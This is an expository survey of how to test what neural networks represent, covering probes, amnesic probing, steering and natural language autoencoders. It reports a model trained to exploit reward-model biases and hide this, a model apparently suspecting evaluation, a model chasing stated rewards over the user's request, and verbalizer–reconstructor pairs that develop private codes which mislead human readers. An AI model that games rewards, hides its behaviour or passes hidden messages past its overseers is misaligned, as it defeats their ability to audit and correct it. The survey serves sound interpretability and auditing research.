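Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that networks can encode properties of their input that are useless for their task. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They kept only the 69,652 training pairs from a large dataset in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help a network choose an answer. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the same number of pairs with mixed tenses.

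They then fitted probes to tell past from present, and tested them on verbs that were not in the probes' training data. For a network that adds up word vectors, the probe scored 82.4% after training on mixed tenses and 82.2% after training on the past tense alone. Across four types of network, the gap was never more than two points. (The probes were small neural networks with 200 hidden units, not linear ones.)

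Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with. When the network that adds up word vectors started from random ones instead, the probe's accuracy fell to about 61%, but it still didn't depend on whether tense had varied in training.

In an artificial task that ruled out any prior knowledge of language, the network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. The experimenters inserted an irrelevant "c" into half of the strings at random, and probes still detected it well above chance. The probes' accuracy fell when the network's vectors were smaller, while accuracy on the main task hardly changed, so spare capacity may explain part of the effect. None of these networks was a transformer, but one counterexample is enough to show that a network may not need the information a probe can decode from it.

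### One intervention, step by step

The simplest intervention deletes the direction a linear probe uses. Let h be the model's vector at some layer and w the probe's weights.

1. Fit the probe and keep w.
2. Run the model on new cases, and at the chosen layer replace each h with h′ = h − (h·w)w/|w|².
3. Let the later layers continue from h′, and record how far the model's accuracy falls.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with random directions in place of w, because any edit might do some damage.

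If h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 1), then h·w is 7 and |w|² is 2, so h′ is (3 − 3.5, 4 − 3.5), or (−0.5, 0.5). The probe's weighted sum is now zero for this case and every other, so the old probe gives them all the same answer.

The model may not use the property even if removing w does much more damage than removing random directions, and it may use the property even if removing w does no damage.

### Amnesic probing

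Removing one direction rarely removes all the information a probe can read. In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) used iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which fits a probe, deletes its directions, and repeats until a new probe does hardly better than always giving the most common answer. They applied INLP to BERT's last layer and checked how often the model could still predict the word at each position. Before any removal, it was correct 94% of the time.

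| Property removed | Probe accuracy before removal (%) | Most common answer (%) | Directions removed, of 768 | Word accuracy after removal (%) | After removing as many random directions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
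| Type of name | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

A probe could find the start of a phrase with 85% accuracy, but removing that information did not hurt BERT's performance. Removing part-of-speech information hurt it greatly. When BERT had to guess hidden words, removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags cut its accuracy from 82% to 17% on words such as "the", but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, its prediction changed from "and" to "rotate" or from "of" to "say".

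The result for grammatical relations is much weaker than it looks. Removing 738 of 768 directions destroys nearly all of the representation, and when words were hidden, removing random directions did exactly as much damage as removing the targeted ones. Elazar and colleagues also report almost no correlation between probe accuracy and a property's importance to the model, but they tested only six properties, too few to establish that.

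The removals that did no harm were all from the last layer. When BERT had to guess hidden words, removing phrase boundaries from some middle layers reduced its accuracy, so the model may use them in earlier layers. Later layers can also rebuild what an edit removes. When the words were visible, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points after the 12 tags were deleted from one of the first seven layers.

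### Removing units instead of directions

In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) compared probing groups of units (single numbers in a network's activations) with removing them, in four image networks. They sorted each layer's units into 16 equal groups by how strongly each unit responded overall and how much more strongly it responded to one class, such as bookcases. They fitted a probe to each group, then set the group to zero and recorded how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

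Probes did well both on units that responded more to the class than to other classes and on units that responded less to it. Removing the units that responded less had no effect on the network's ability to identify the class. Removing the units that were both most selective and most active did the most damage. In one layer of AlexNet, it pushed "bookcase" down by nearly 300 places. Hayne and colleagues conclude that probes are useful to the extent that the units they pick out overlap with the ones the network needs.

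*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) found a similar overlap in a language model that judged statements true or false. The paper used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a vector into many features, few of them active at once. Removing 16 features changed 90 of 800 answers when the features ranked highly both for a truth probe and for their estimated effect on the output, but far fewer when only the probe ranked them highly. The overlapping features affected the output without making it more truthful, since 86 of the 90 changes were from "true" to "false".

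A unit can also seem useless because other units have the same function. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) found that removing a single unit for a grammatical distinction hardly changed a model's predictions, because training had spread the distinction over many units. It recommends removing directions instead, which affects all of those units at once.

### When removal damages something else

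A probe's direction may include features other than the property it predicts. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can happen even when the property's own features are enough for perfect accuracy. Their proof concerns classifiers that maximise the margin, the distance between the decision boundary and the nearest case.

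For example, suppose the loan model's vector has two numbers. The first is positive if the applicant missed a payment, and the model's decision depends only on its sign. The second is positive if the applicant applied online, and the model doesn't use it. Most people who missed payments applied online, so the first two rows of the table are the common ones.

| Applicant | Vector | After removing the probe's direction |
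|---|---|---|
| Missed a payment, applied online | (1, 1) | (0, 0) |
| Missed none, applied on paper | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) |
| Missed none, applied online | (−1, 3) | (−2, 2) |
| Missed a payment, applied on paper | (1, −3) | (2, −2) |

A probe for online applications could use the second number alone, with a margin of 1. But weighting both numbers equally gives a margin of 1.41, so a maximum-margin probe has w = (1, 1). Removing that direction makes the two common kinds of applicant identical, so the model can no longer predict which of them missed a payment. Its accuracy falls sharply, and an experimenter would wrongly conclude that it had been using whether the application was online. The edit also leaves some of the information it was meant to remove, because the second number still separates online from paper applications in the last two rows. Another round of INLP would reduce every vector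 to (0, 0).

Comparison with random directions would not reveal the mistake. Neither would another control from *Amnesic Probing*, in which the experimenters give the true property back to the model, retrain its output layer, and take recovered performance as a sign that the removal was specific. Here performance would recover completely, because the edited vectors show who missed a payment once it is known how each person applied.

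Kumar and colleagues confirmed the problem in trained language classifiers. They first trained each classifier on data in which the unwanted property never varied, so the classifier could not learn to use that property. In the sentence-pair task, the property was the presence of words such as "nobody" and "never". Whenever the property and the label were correlated in the data used for removal, INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing. On two tasks with Twitter posts, accuracy fell below 60%. Kumar and colleagues recommend testing any removal method on a model known not to use the property, where the method should have no effect.

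### When removal leaves the property behind

*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tests the opposite failure. Suppose a vector stores *a* twice, as (*a*, *a*), and a probe uses only the first number. Deleting the probe's direction leaves (0, *a*). The old probe fails, but a new one recovers *a* perfectly from the second number. If the model's later layers use the first number, the model fails too, and if they use the second, its output doesn't change. In both cases the edited vector still contains *a*, so neither outcome shows whether the model could work without it. To find out whether an edit removed a property, an experimenter has to fit a new probe to the edited vectors.

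Jiang did this for small networks trained on three tasks:

- **Parity:** keep track of whether the number of 1s so far in a string of 0s and 1s is odd or even.
- **S₃:** keep track of the order of three items through a series of swaps and rotations.
- **Dyck-2:** count how many brackets are open, with two types of bracket.

Jiang trained 60 networks, four for each combination of task and design. The five designs were the transformer, two state-space models (Mamba and Mamba-2), which update a running summary of the text, and two older recurrent networks (LSTM and GRU). Each network had four layers and, in this comparison, used vectors of 128 numbers.

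After the removal of one direction, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of the 60 networks. On Dyck-2, the edit cost close to a third of the model's task accuracy while the new probe lost nothing. On Parity and S₃, the edit cost at most 4.9%, which would normally suggest that the models didn't use what the probe had found. (An appendix gives single-direction losses of 19% and 32% for two of the Parity models, which is hard to reconcile with that range.)

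Jiang then used INLP to remove many more directions, up to 100 on Parity and S₃. The table shows the share of above-chance accuracy that the models lost, averaged over the four copies, with the loss from removing the same number of random directions in brackets. For Dyck-2 it shows the loss after removing 32 directions, because removing 100 random ones does serious damage there.

| Network | Parity | S₃ | Dyck-2 |
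|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.945 (0.001) | 0.968 (0.039) | 0.829 (0.038) |
| Mamba | 0.464 (0.000) | 0.974 (0.010) | 0.564 (0.032) |
| Mamba-2 | 0.972 (0.000) | 0.981 (0.021) | 0.672 (0.010) |
| LSTM | 0.965 (0.000) | 0.925 (0.000) | 0.571 (0.281) |
| GRU | 0.779 (0.024) | 0.853 (0.028) | 0.726 (0.140) |

The models clearly depended on these directions, so the small losses from removing only one were misleading. But the property in these tasks is also the answer the model has to give, and on Parity and S₃ the edited layer was usually the last, where a model can hardly give the right answer once the property is removed. The results are therefore better evidence against the single-direction test than about properties that a model might represent without using.

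The larger removal was often incomplete too. After 100 directions were removed from the Parity LSTMs, new probes still scored 0.859, but the models had lost nearly all their accuracy. By Jiang's own argument, that loss shows only that the models needed those directions, not that they needed the property. In one Mamba network, a new probe was at chance after 23 directions were removed, but the model still solved Parity. The answer probably survived in a form that linear probes miss.

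Larger, pretrained models gave similar results on Parity. Pythia-160M lost 0.71 of its above-chance accuracy and Mamba-130M lost 0.89 after removal of up to 256 of 768 directions, while removing random directions led to losses of less than 0.03. Across Parity and Dyck-2, however, only 4 of the 16 removals reduced new probes to chance accuracy.

Jiang also found that the layer where a probe does best differs from the layer where removing its direction does the most damage. On Dyck-2, the probe for Pythia-160M peaked at layer 11, but the damage peaked at layer 7, with a loss of 30 points. For Mamba-130M, the probe peaked at layer 23 and the damage at layer 19. When several layers tie for the best probe, the result can depend on which one is chosen. In the small Mamba networks, removing the direction lowered performance by 0.12 to 0.14 at one tied layer and had no effect at another.

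*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) tried to remove a truth-related property, but the property remained almost fully decodable at layer 24, with scores of 0.91 to 1.00. The paper therefore draws no conclusion from the lack of an effect on behaviour.

### Enough to steer, but not needed

Experimenters often add a multiple of w to a vector instead of removing w. If this changes the model's behaviour in the expected way, the direction is sufficient to steer the model. This doesn't show that the direction is necessary, because removing it might leave the behaviour unchanged.

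Suppose a model refuses whenever the first number in its vector is positive, and a probe for refusal has the weights w = (1, 5) because the second number is correlated with the first. For an applicant with the vector (1, 1), subtracting 2w gives (−1, −9), and the model approves. Removing the vector's component along w instead gives about (0.77, −0.15), and the model still refuses. Subtracting a large enough multiple of w changes the decision because it makes the first number negative, even though most of the probe's weight is on the second number, which the model ignores.

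Jiang's experiments with Mamba-130M show the same difference on a larger scale. On Parity, copying the whole layer 22 vector from a run on one input into a run on another moved the output 97.5% of the way to the first input's answer, but removing the probe's direction at that layer barely reduced performance. The whole vector was nearly sufficient to determine the answer, although no single direction in it seemed necessary.

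An intervention can also change a property's value instead of deleting it. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) extended amnesic probing in this way. Changing the value allows a more specific prediction. If the model uses the property, its output should move towards the answer that matches the new value, not merely get worse.

### An evidence standard with two nulls

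*What Would Falsify It?* examines whether a language model's explanation of its answer draws on what caused the answer. The experimenter added a sentence to each of 2,116 multiple-choice questions, reporting that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue made that answer 64 to 68 percentage points more common, but the explanations mentioned the expert in only 0.4% to 6.4% of cases. A model might use the cue while explaining without mentioning it, so the text alone cannot show whether the explanation draws on the cue.

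The study fitted directions that represent which option the cue named. These directions predicted how a model's vectors change with the cue, with an R² of 0.94 to 0.97 on held-out questions. The study then either erased the direction or replaced its value with the one for a different option, and measured how far the model's next-word probabilities moved at the start of the explanation. A score of 1 means the probabilities moved as far as they would if the cue itself had named the other option.

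Every effect had to compete with two nulls, which are directions that should carry no information about the cue:

- The **shuffled-label null** is the control direction described earlier, which the study fitted after randomly reassigning the option letters for each training question.
- The **covariance-matched null** is a random direction drawn so that its numbers vary and correlate as the model's own vectors do.

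Before analysing the test questions, the study set three conditions for claiming that the explanation uses the cue. The confidence interval for the real direction's effect had to exclude zero. The upper end of the 95% interval for the ratio of the null's effect to the real direction's effect had to be below 0.5. The null's effect also had to lie between −0.1 and 0.1.

| Model | Clearest effect of the real direction | Outcome |
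|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | None distinguishable from zero | Fails |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.0001 (replacing) | Fails, because the effect is tiny and not specific to the cue |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.0028 (erasing) | Beats the covariance-matched null but fails against the shuffled-label null |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.0005 (replacing) | Passes, but with much larger edits than the nulls |

The shuffled-label null was stricter than the covariance-matched null. For Llama-3.2-3B, a study that used only the covariance-matched null would have reported a success. One likely reason is that a shuffled direction, unlike a random one, still comes from real differences between prompts with different cues. The shuffled-label null may therefore be too strict if some of what it picks up is a genuine response to the cue.

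The one pass, in Llama-3.2-1B, is doubtful because the real edit was about three times as large as the shuffled-label edit and twelve times as large as the covariance-matched one, which could explain its greater effect. Scaling every direction to the same length doesn't make the edits equal in size, since an edit's size also depends on how far the model's vectors extend along that direction.

Copying activations from the answering step into the explaining step failed in a similar way. Activations from a run with the original cue moved the output by 0.194, and activations from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189. Almost none of the movement therefore depended on which option the cue named.

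The evidence still supports the claims that the cue changes the models' answers and that probes can recover it from their vectors. How often the cue changes a model's answers is largely independent of how well probes can recover it. The cue changed Llama-3.2-1B's answers less than half as often as Llama-3.2-3B's (29.7 points against 63.8), but probes could decode it about equally well in both. The further claim that the explanation uses the cue remains unproved.

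The study does not refute this either. It edited one direction at one position, in the layer where the cue was easiest to decode, and Jiang's results suggest that layer can be the wrong one to edit. The cue also stayed in the prompt, so the model could read it again while writing its explanation.

### What decodability is enough for

Defenders of probes can reply that for many purposes it doesn't matter whether the model uses what the probe detects. If a bank wants a warning that its model is about to refuse someone, it only needs a probe that predicts refusals. If the bank worries that its stored vectors reveal where applicants live, it only matters whether somebody could extract that information. Ravichander and colleagues also regard probes as useful for finding out what information a representation makes available to another system.

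Testing for a label copy is another such use, because content beyond the label counts even if the model never used it.

A probe used as a warning system must still remain accurate over time. Kumar and colleagues' result implies that a probe may rely partly on features that merely happen to accompany the property, and the probe will become less accurate if those features stop accompanying the property. Testing the probe on new kinds of cases can reveal this reliance without any intervention.

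Defenders can also object that the model may never produce a vector like the edited one. In the loan example, every applicant with a missed payment is refused. If a vector holds both a and the verdict, changing a from 0 to 1 for an approved applicant creates a combination that never occurs, and the later layers' response to it may reveal little about how they normally work.

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows how easily an intervention can produce a vector outside the range the model normally produces. Suppose a class's vectors fill a circle of radius r around its centre, with one vector at (r, 0) from the centre and another at (0, r). Combining the first coordinate of the first vector with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is about 1.41r from the centre and so outside the circle.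 The paper reports that three common intervention methods produce such vectors in real models.

Some departures from natural vectors are harmless. If the next layer multiplies the vector by a matrix W, and the edit adds a vector v for which Wv = 0, the layer's output doesn't change. Other departures activate parts of the network that are normally inactive, and can even produce the behaviour the experimenter predicted, for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues reduced the problem in a language model with 7 billion parameters by training the intervention to keep edited vectors close to natural ones, with no loss of accuracy in the intended effects. In their view, the harm depends on the claim, so a departure doesn't prove that an intervention's result is wrong. For example, an edit that leaves a layer's output unchanged can still mislead someone who wants to know what each weight in that layer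 contributes.

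## Tests on explanations of activations written in words

Several methods now describe a language model's activations in ordinary sentences. An activation is the vector the model computes at one layer after processing a text up to a certain word. Tests of these explanations need to rule out that they only restate the input text or its topic. For example, "A formal passage on Korean court history that breaks off in the middle of a title" may be an accurate description, but anyone could write it after reading the passage, without looking at the model.

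Mutual information can't show whether a description goes beyond the text, because a model computes its activations from the text and its own weights. A reader who knew both and could do the computation would learn nothing from a description of an activation. Real readers don't know what the weights contain and couldn't do the computation, so a description may still tell them something. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) calls information privileged if someone can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model.

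### How a natural language autoencoder works

An autoencoder is a network that learns to compress its input and then reproduce it from the compressed form. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, May 2026), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced a version whose compressed form is English text. It is built from two copies of the model being studied. The first, the verbalizer, receives a prompt in which the activation replaces one word's vector, and generates a few short paragraphs about the activation. The second, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation, and converts the paragraphs into a vector.

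Let h be the activation and ĥ the reconstructor's output. Training minimises the average squared distance between them, and the usual score is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

loss = average of |h − ĥ|²

FVE = 1 − loss / (average of |h − mean activation|²)

This is the R² from feature regression, pooled over all the numbers in the vector, with a text replacing the features. A value of 1 again means a perfect result.

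Unmodified copies of a model write nonsense when they receive an activation in place of a word, so training begins with a warm start. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists the four or five features that a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The last item always describes the end of the snippet. The verbalizer learns to produce these lists from activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce activations from the lists. This usually gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4.

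Reinforcement learning then trains the verbalizer to write explanations, with a higher reward the closer the reconstructor gets to the original activation. Meanwhile, the reconstructor keeps learning by ordinary regression. A penalty discourages the verbalizer from drifting from its warm-start style. The finished autoencoders score 0.6 to 0.8. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable or related in meaning to the activation.

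An explanation could reach such a score by giving only the gist of the input. Suppose the topic of a text accounts for 40% of the variance in activations, the last word for 35% and everything else for 25%, and that the three vary independently. An explanation that correctly names the topic and the last word would let the reconstructor reach an FVE of 0.75. The verbalizer could also add false details without lowering the score, provided the reconstructor ignores them.

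### Evidence from the method's developers

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders for three of Anthropic's models and tested them on five tasks with known answers. The explanations became more informative during training, although one gain for Claude Opus 4.6 was only from 83% to 86%. The researchers acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on all five tasks. The results are therefore useful for comparing autoencoders, but they can't show that the explanations contain information that couldn't be inferred from the input text.

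Their steering experiments are stronger evidence. Opus 4.6 had to complete a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the explanation at the line break suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The experimenters changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout the explanation. They passed both versions through the reconstructor, took the difference Δ between the two vectors, and added it to the model's activation:

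h → h + α|h| Δ/|Δ|

where α sets the strength of the edit. With a large enough α, the model stopped using "rabbit", and about half of its completions succeeded in rhyming with "mouse" or "house". Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited text had no effect on Opus 4.6, though it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a different layer.

The difference vector might just have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoided this problem. The user asked for an odd number, but according to the prompt even numbers would be rewarded, and Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. When the experimenters changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the explanation and steered with the difference vector, the model gave odd numbers more often than when they steered with a random vector. However, the behaviour was fragile, and the experiment didn't appear to replicate on the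 public version of the model.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, accept that these experiments reveal a state causally linked to the model's choice, but not that the state is a belief about rewards. The difference vector carries the content of the edit, so the model may respond as it would to a prompt with the same content. The experiments also test the reconstructor more than the verbalizer. An experimenter could write two texts by hand, one about a rabbit and one about a mouse, and steer with the difference between their reconstructions. If that worked equally well, the steering result would not be evidence that the verbalizer's original text was true.

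An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In an audit of the model, the explanations referred to Russian well before the answer began. This suggested that the training data contained translated prompts with untranslated answers. The researchers could check this independently, and they later found such data.

They also tested whether the method helps an automated auditor. Other researchers had trained the target, a version of Haiku 3.5, to exploit known biases in reward models (the systems that score a model's answers during training) and to hide this. It had learned about these biases from documents describing an invented Oxford study. Auditing agents with access to the autoencoder could find the root cause of this behavior without seeing the model's training data, but sparse autoencoders didn't reliably help.

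The explanations also contain many false claims. One described a text on Korean historical records as citing a chronicle that the text never mentioned. Claims about a text's theme were more often true than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring words were more often true than isolated ones. Deleting a true claim hurt the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but only on average. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise users to read explanations for their themes and to confirm anything important by another method.

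These error rates cover only claims about the input, which can be checked against the text. Claims about the model's own state are harder to check. In several evaluations, for instance, the explanations suggested that Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested, though its answers never mentioned this. When the researchers made the prompts more realistic, this signal weakened or stayed the same, as it should if it tracks suspicion. Šekrst and Geld reply that a state representing only how artificial a prompt looks would change in the same way.

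### A baseline that never sees the activation

Li and colleagues tested two earlier methods to see whether a verbalizer needs the activation at all. Patchscopes copies the activation for one word into another run of a language model, with a prompt that asks about the activation. It needs no training when both runs use the same model. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) trains the model that reads the activations on LatentQA, a set of questions and answers about activations, and gives it one layer's activations for every word of the input.

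The test questions came from earlier work on these methods and asked for facts such as the currency of a country named in the input. For the baseline, Li and colleagues gave the input text and the question to an ordinary copy of the model, but gave it no activations.

| Method | What it receives | Llama 3 | Ministral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only baseline | The input text | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| LIT | Activations for every word | 0.64 | 0.61 |
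| Patchscopes | The activation for one word | 0.38 | 0.27 |

Neither method beat the baseline on average. On Ministral, LIT would have nearly matched the baseline without one category, matching stars to constellations, where it scored 0.39 against the baseline's 0.67. Patchscopes did badly even though an answer counted as correct if it appeared in any of the many outputs produced by inserting the activation at different layers.

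A verbalizer might answer such questions by recovering the input from the activations and then using its own knowledge. To test whether this was possible, Li and colleagues trained a model to reconstruct texts from their activations at layer 15 of Llama 3. An ordinary copy of Llama 3 then answered the questions from the reconstructed text alone. Its accuracy averaged 0.64 across the six categories, compared with 0.61 for LIT at the same layer, although LIT did better on two of them. The activations therefore contained enough of the input to explain most of LIT's success. LIT's scores can't rule out that it worked this way, though the experiment doesn't prove that it did.

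A better test needs facts that only one of the two models was trained on. Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods, sports and other attributes, and trained the target model, whose activations the verbalizer reads, on their biographies. The next table shows how average accuracy over six attributes depended on which model was trained on these biographies.

| Which model knows the invented people | LIT | Patchscopes |
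|---|---|---|
| Only the target | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.24 | 0.35 |
| Only the verbalizer | 0.27 | 0.37 |

The verbalizer failed in the first row and succeeded in the last, the reverse of what a faithful verbalizer should do. Li and colleagues trained it on a version with at most ten possible answers per attribute, so some of its correct answers may be guesses. The zeros are weaker evidence than the last row because the activations may not have held the answers in an accessible form. In the setting where both models knew the people, a linear probe on the target's activations averaged only 0.25.

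The study didn't test natural language autoencoders, but its result is relevant to the audit of Haiku 3.5. The verbalizer in that audit started as a copy of the model under investigation, so its weights held knowledge of the invented Oxford study. When its explanations mentioned the Oxford study, the knowledge may have come from those weights instead of the activation. The source hardly matters to an auditor looking for leads, but it does matter for the claim that the text describes the activation. Explanations from autoencoders trained at a later layer often mentioned specific biases but not reward models, which suggests that the activation did contribute.

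A text-only baseline also depends on which model reads the text. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, asked Qwen3-8B to guess a blogger's age group, the period of a book and the native language of an essay's writer. The model received either the document or autoencoder explanations of four to eight activations from random points in the document. Qwen3-8B did better with the explanations for almost all 32 phrasings of the question. Claude Opus 4.8, a far more capable model, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when both read the documents directly, which leaves less for explanations to add.

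The explanation made information usable for a reader that couldn't extract it from the original text. This is good evidence that Qwen3-8B's explanations can help Qwen3-8B, but not that they contain information a strong reader of the text would miss.

### Claims that the score ignores

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, examined a publicly released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B. The first step was to measure chance. Dingeto compared each reconstruction with the activation from a different case, using the cosine, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average cosine for these mismatched pairs is the floor, and the normalised score is

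r = (cosine with the right activation − floor) / (1 − floor)

The explanations scored 0.84, against a floor of almost exactly zero, while the raw input text scored only 0.27. The explanations therefore help the reconstructor more than the input text does, though part of the gap arises because the reconstructor was trained on texts in the style of explanations.

Paraphrasing the explanations left the score at 0.75, but shuffling their words lowered it to 0.32 and masking their content words lowered it to 0.04. This shows that the reconstructor responds to what the text is about.

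Dingeto tested individual claims by changing one at a time to a false alternative and measuring how much the score fell. If an explanation scores 0.84 and still scores 0.83 after "Korean" is changed to "Japanese", the reconstruction hardly depends on that word. A claim counts as grounded if the score falls by more than a threshold. Of 1,517 specific claims, 4.2% were grounded at a threshold of 0.02, 2.1% at 0.05 and 1.6% at 0.10.

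The figure of about 2% is a lower bound, because a similar test based on the reconstruction score detected only 28% of the topics that the activations were known to represent. The figure also depends heavily on the quality of the edits. One language model that Dingeto tried as an editor often changed more than the target claim, which made claims look grounded about seven times as often. The editor used for the final figures made valid changes 99.3% of the time.

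The overall score of 0.84 is not evidence that the 98% of claims that aren't grounded are true. Some may still be true, because a claim can be true without affecting the reconstruction. Dingeto attributes much of the problem to the activation, which seems to hold few of these specifics in a readable form. Linear probes were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the gist.

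The warm start strongly affects how plausible the claims are. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner warm-started one autoencoder with deliberately implausible summaries and another with ordinary ones. After reinforcement learning, the two had almost the same FVE (0.68 and 0.70), but 0.7% of the first autoencoder's claims were plausible, compared with 7.6% of the second's.

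Even the implausible summaries usually quoted the final word of the text correctly, which may have been enough for a good reconstruction. In a further run, the warm start used only the last paragraph of each ordinary summary, which describes the final word, and the autoencoder still reached 0.67. These experiments on Qwen2.5-7B were small, but they suggest that most of an explanation can be wrong or missing without lowering the score much.

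Bazzani and Mossing found that scores on all their tests improved early in reinforcement learning, but scores on the period of a book and on methods used in mental arithmetic later fell while reconstruction kept improving. Rewarding true claims and penalising false ones in a short final phase made the explanations substantially more accurate, with little loss on most other tests. Applying the same reward throughout training made the explanations vague and hedged.

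### Private codes

A verbalizer and reconstructor that train together can also develop a code of their own. Denamganaï proves that no reconstruction score can detect this. Let σ be any consistent way of swapping texts, such as exchanging "rabbit" and "mouse" everywhere. If the verbalizer applies the swap and the reconstructor undoes it, the result is

(reconstructor ∘ σ⁻¹) ∘ (σ ∘ verbalizer) = reconstructor ∘ verbalizer

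where ∘ means that the step on the right happens first. The vectors that come out are the same, so the score is too, but a person who reads "mouse" will be wrong about the rabbit.

Dingeto found such codes in small networks trained on stories from a template. Each story mentioned a name, a place and an object before the point where the verbalizer read the activation, and an activity and an ending after it. In one story, Mia was in a forest with a compass. The explanation had a score of 0.94 and made these claims:

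| Claim | True? | Fall in score after changing it |
|---|---|---|
| The character is Mia | yes | 0.01 |
| She is at the market | no | 0.10 |
| She carries a mirror | no | 0.11 |
| She goes on to paint | no | 0.14 |
| She finds a shell | no | 0.00 |

The reconstruction depended on three false claims and hardly at all on the true one. "Paint" can't have been a misreading of the activation, because the story hadn't yet reached the activity. The word carried some other information from the verbalizer to the reconstructor.

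An independent reconstructor, trained without this pair's texts, revealed the code. With it, the share of grounded claims in the parts of the stories where codes occurred fell from 0.53–0.89 to 0.08–0.23, while true claims that had been grounded stayed grounded. Codes appeared in all five runs with standard training.

Released autoencoders seem less affected by private codes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased their explanations, reordered the paragraphs and translated them into French, and the FVE fell only slightly. Denamganaï tested whether a reconstructor could use an explanation to pick out a true description of a conversation. For Qwen2.5-7B's explanations, the reconstructor from Gemma's autoencoder did at least as well as Qwen's own. Gemma's reconstructor had an advantage with Gemma's explanations, but it disappeared when the true descriptions were paraphrased. Private codes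 are therefore a real risk of this kind of training, but they don't explain why the released explanations contain so many false details.

### Changing the model instead of the verbalizer

Dingeto also tried rewarding the verbalizer for grounded claims. This improved the reward, mainly because the verbalizer restructured its sentences, but the share of grounded claims in the independent test didn't rise. An alternative method, RECAP, trains the model under study. It attaches linear predictors to one of the model's layers and makes them predict chosen content, such as the place in a story, while the model learns its usual task:

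total loss = language-modelling loss + w × loss of the linear predictors

The weight w controls how strongly training favours content that a linear probe can read. In the story experiments, probes fitted after training recovered the chosen content perfectly, a newly trained verbalizer stated it correctly almost every time, and the codes disappeared. The language-modelling loss rose by only 0.001 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits).

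The results on Pythia-160M, a small pretrained language model, were more modest. New probes for 64 chosen words reached an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.77 to 0.80 without RECAP. The words the verbalizer stated were correct 44% to 46% of the time, up from about 6%. Probes were therefore more reliable than the verbalizer's text for reading the content. They could also check the text, since they ranked true claims above false ones with an AUROC of 0.96, up from 0.82 without RECAP.

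RECAP changes the model, so it can't explain a finished model as it stands. The extra readability largely disappeared within 250 steps of further training without the predictors. The model may not use the readable content, since replacing the activation at the trained layer barely changed its behaviour.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

Counterfactual simulation can also test explanations of activations. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a test using CHIVE, a system that finds unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompts to investigate the cause. In one example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of the function randomNum in 26 of 30 answers. After CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in only 1 of 30.

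In the test, a predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, received a conversation and a proposed edit and judged whether the edit would change the behaviour. An edit counted as effective if it had changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and as ineffective if it had changed it by at most 15. The predictor worked either from the conversation alone or with one of three tools for reading activations: a natural language autoencoder, a sparse autoencoder or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations.

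None of the tools improved predictions over the conversation alone for either model studied. The result held with other predictors, with different settings, and after repeated attempts to improve how the predictor used the tools. The explanations usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but these were already visible in the conversation. For edits that did change the behaviour, the explanations explicitly connected that part of the prompt to the behaviour in only 0.6% of cases. Some explanations helped, such as one that described the function as generating a number between min and max, but misleading ones cancelled out the gains.

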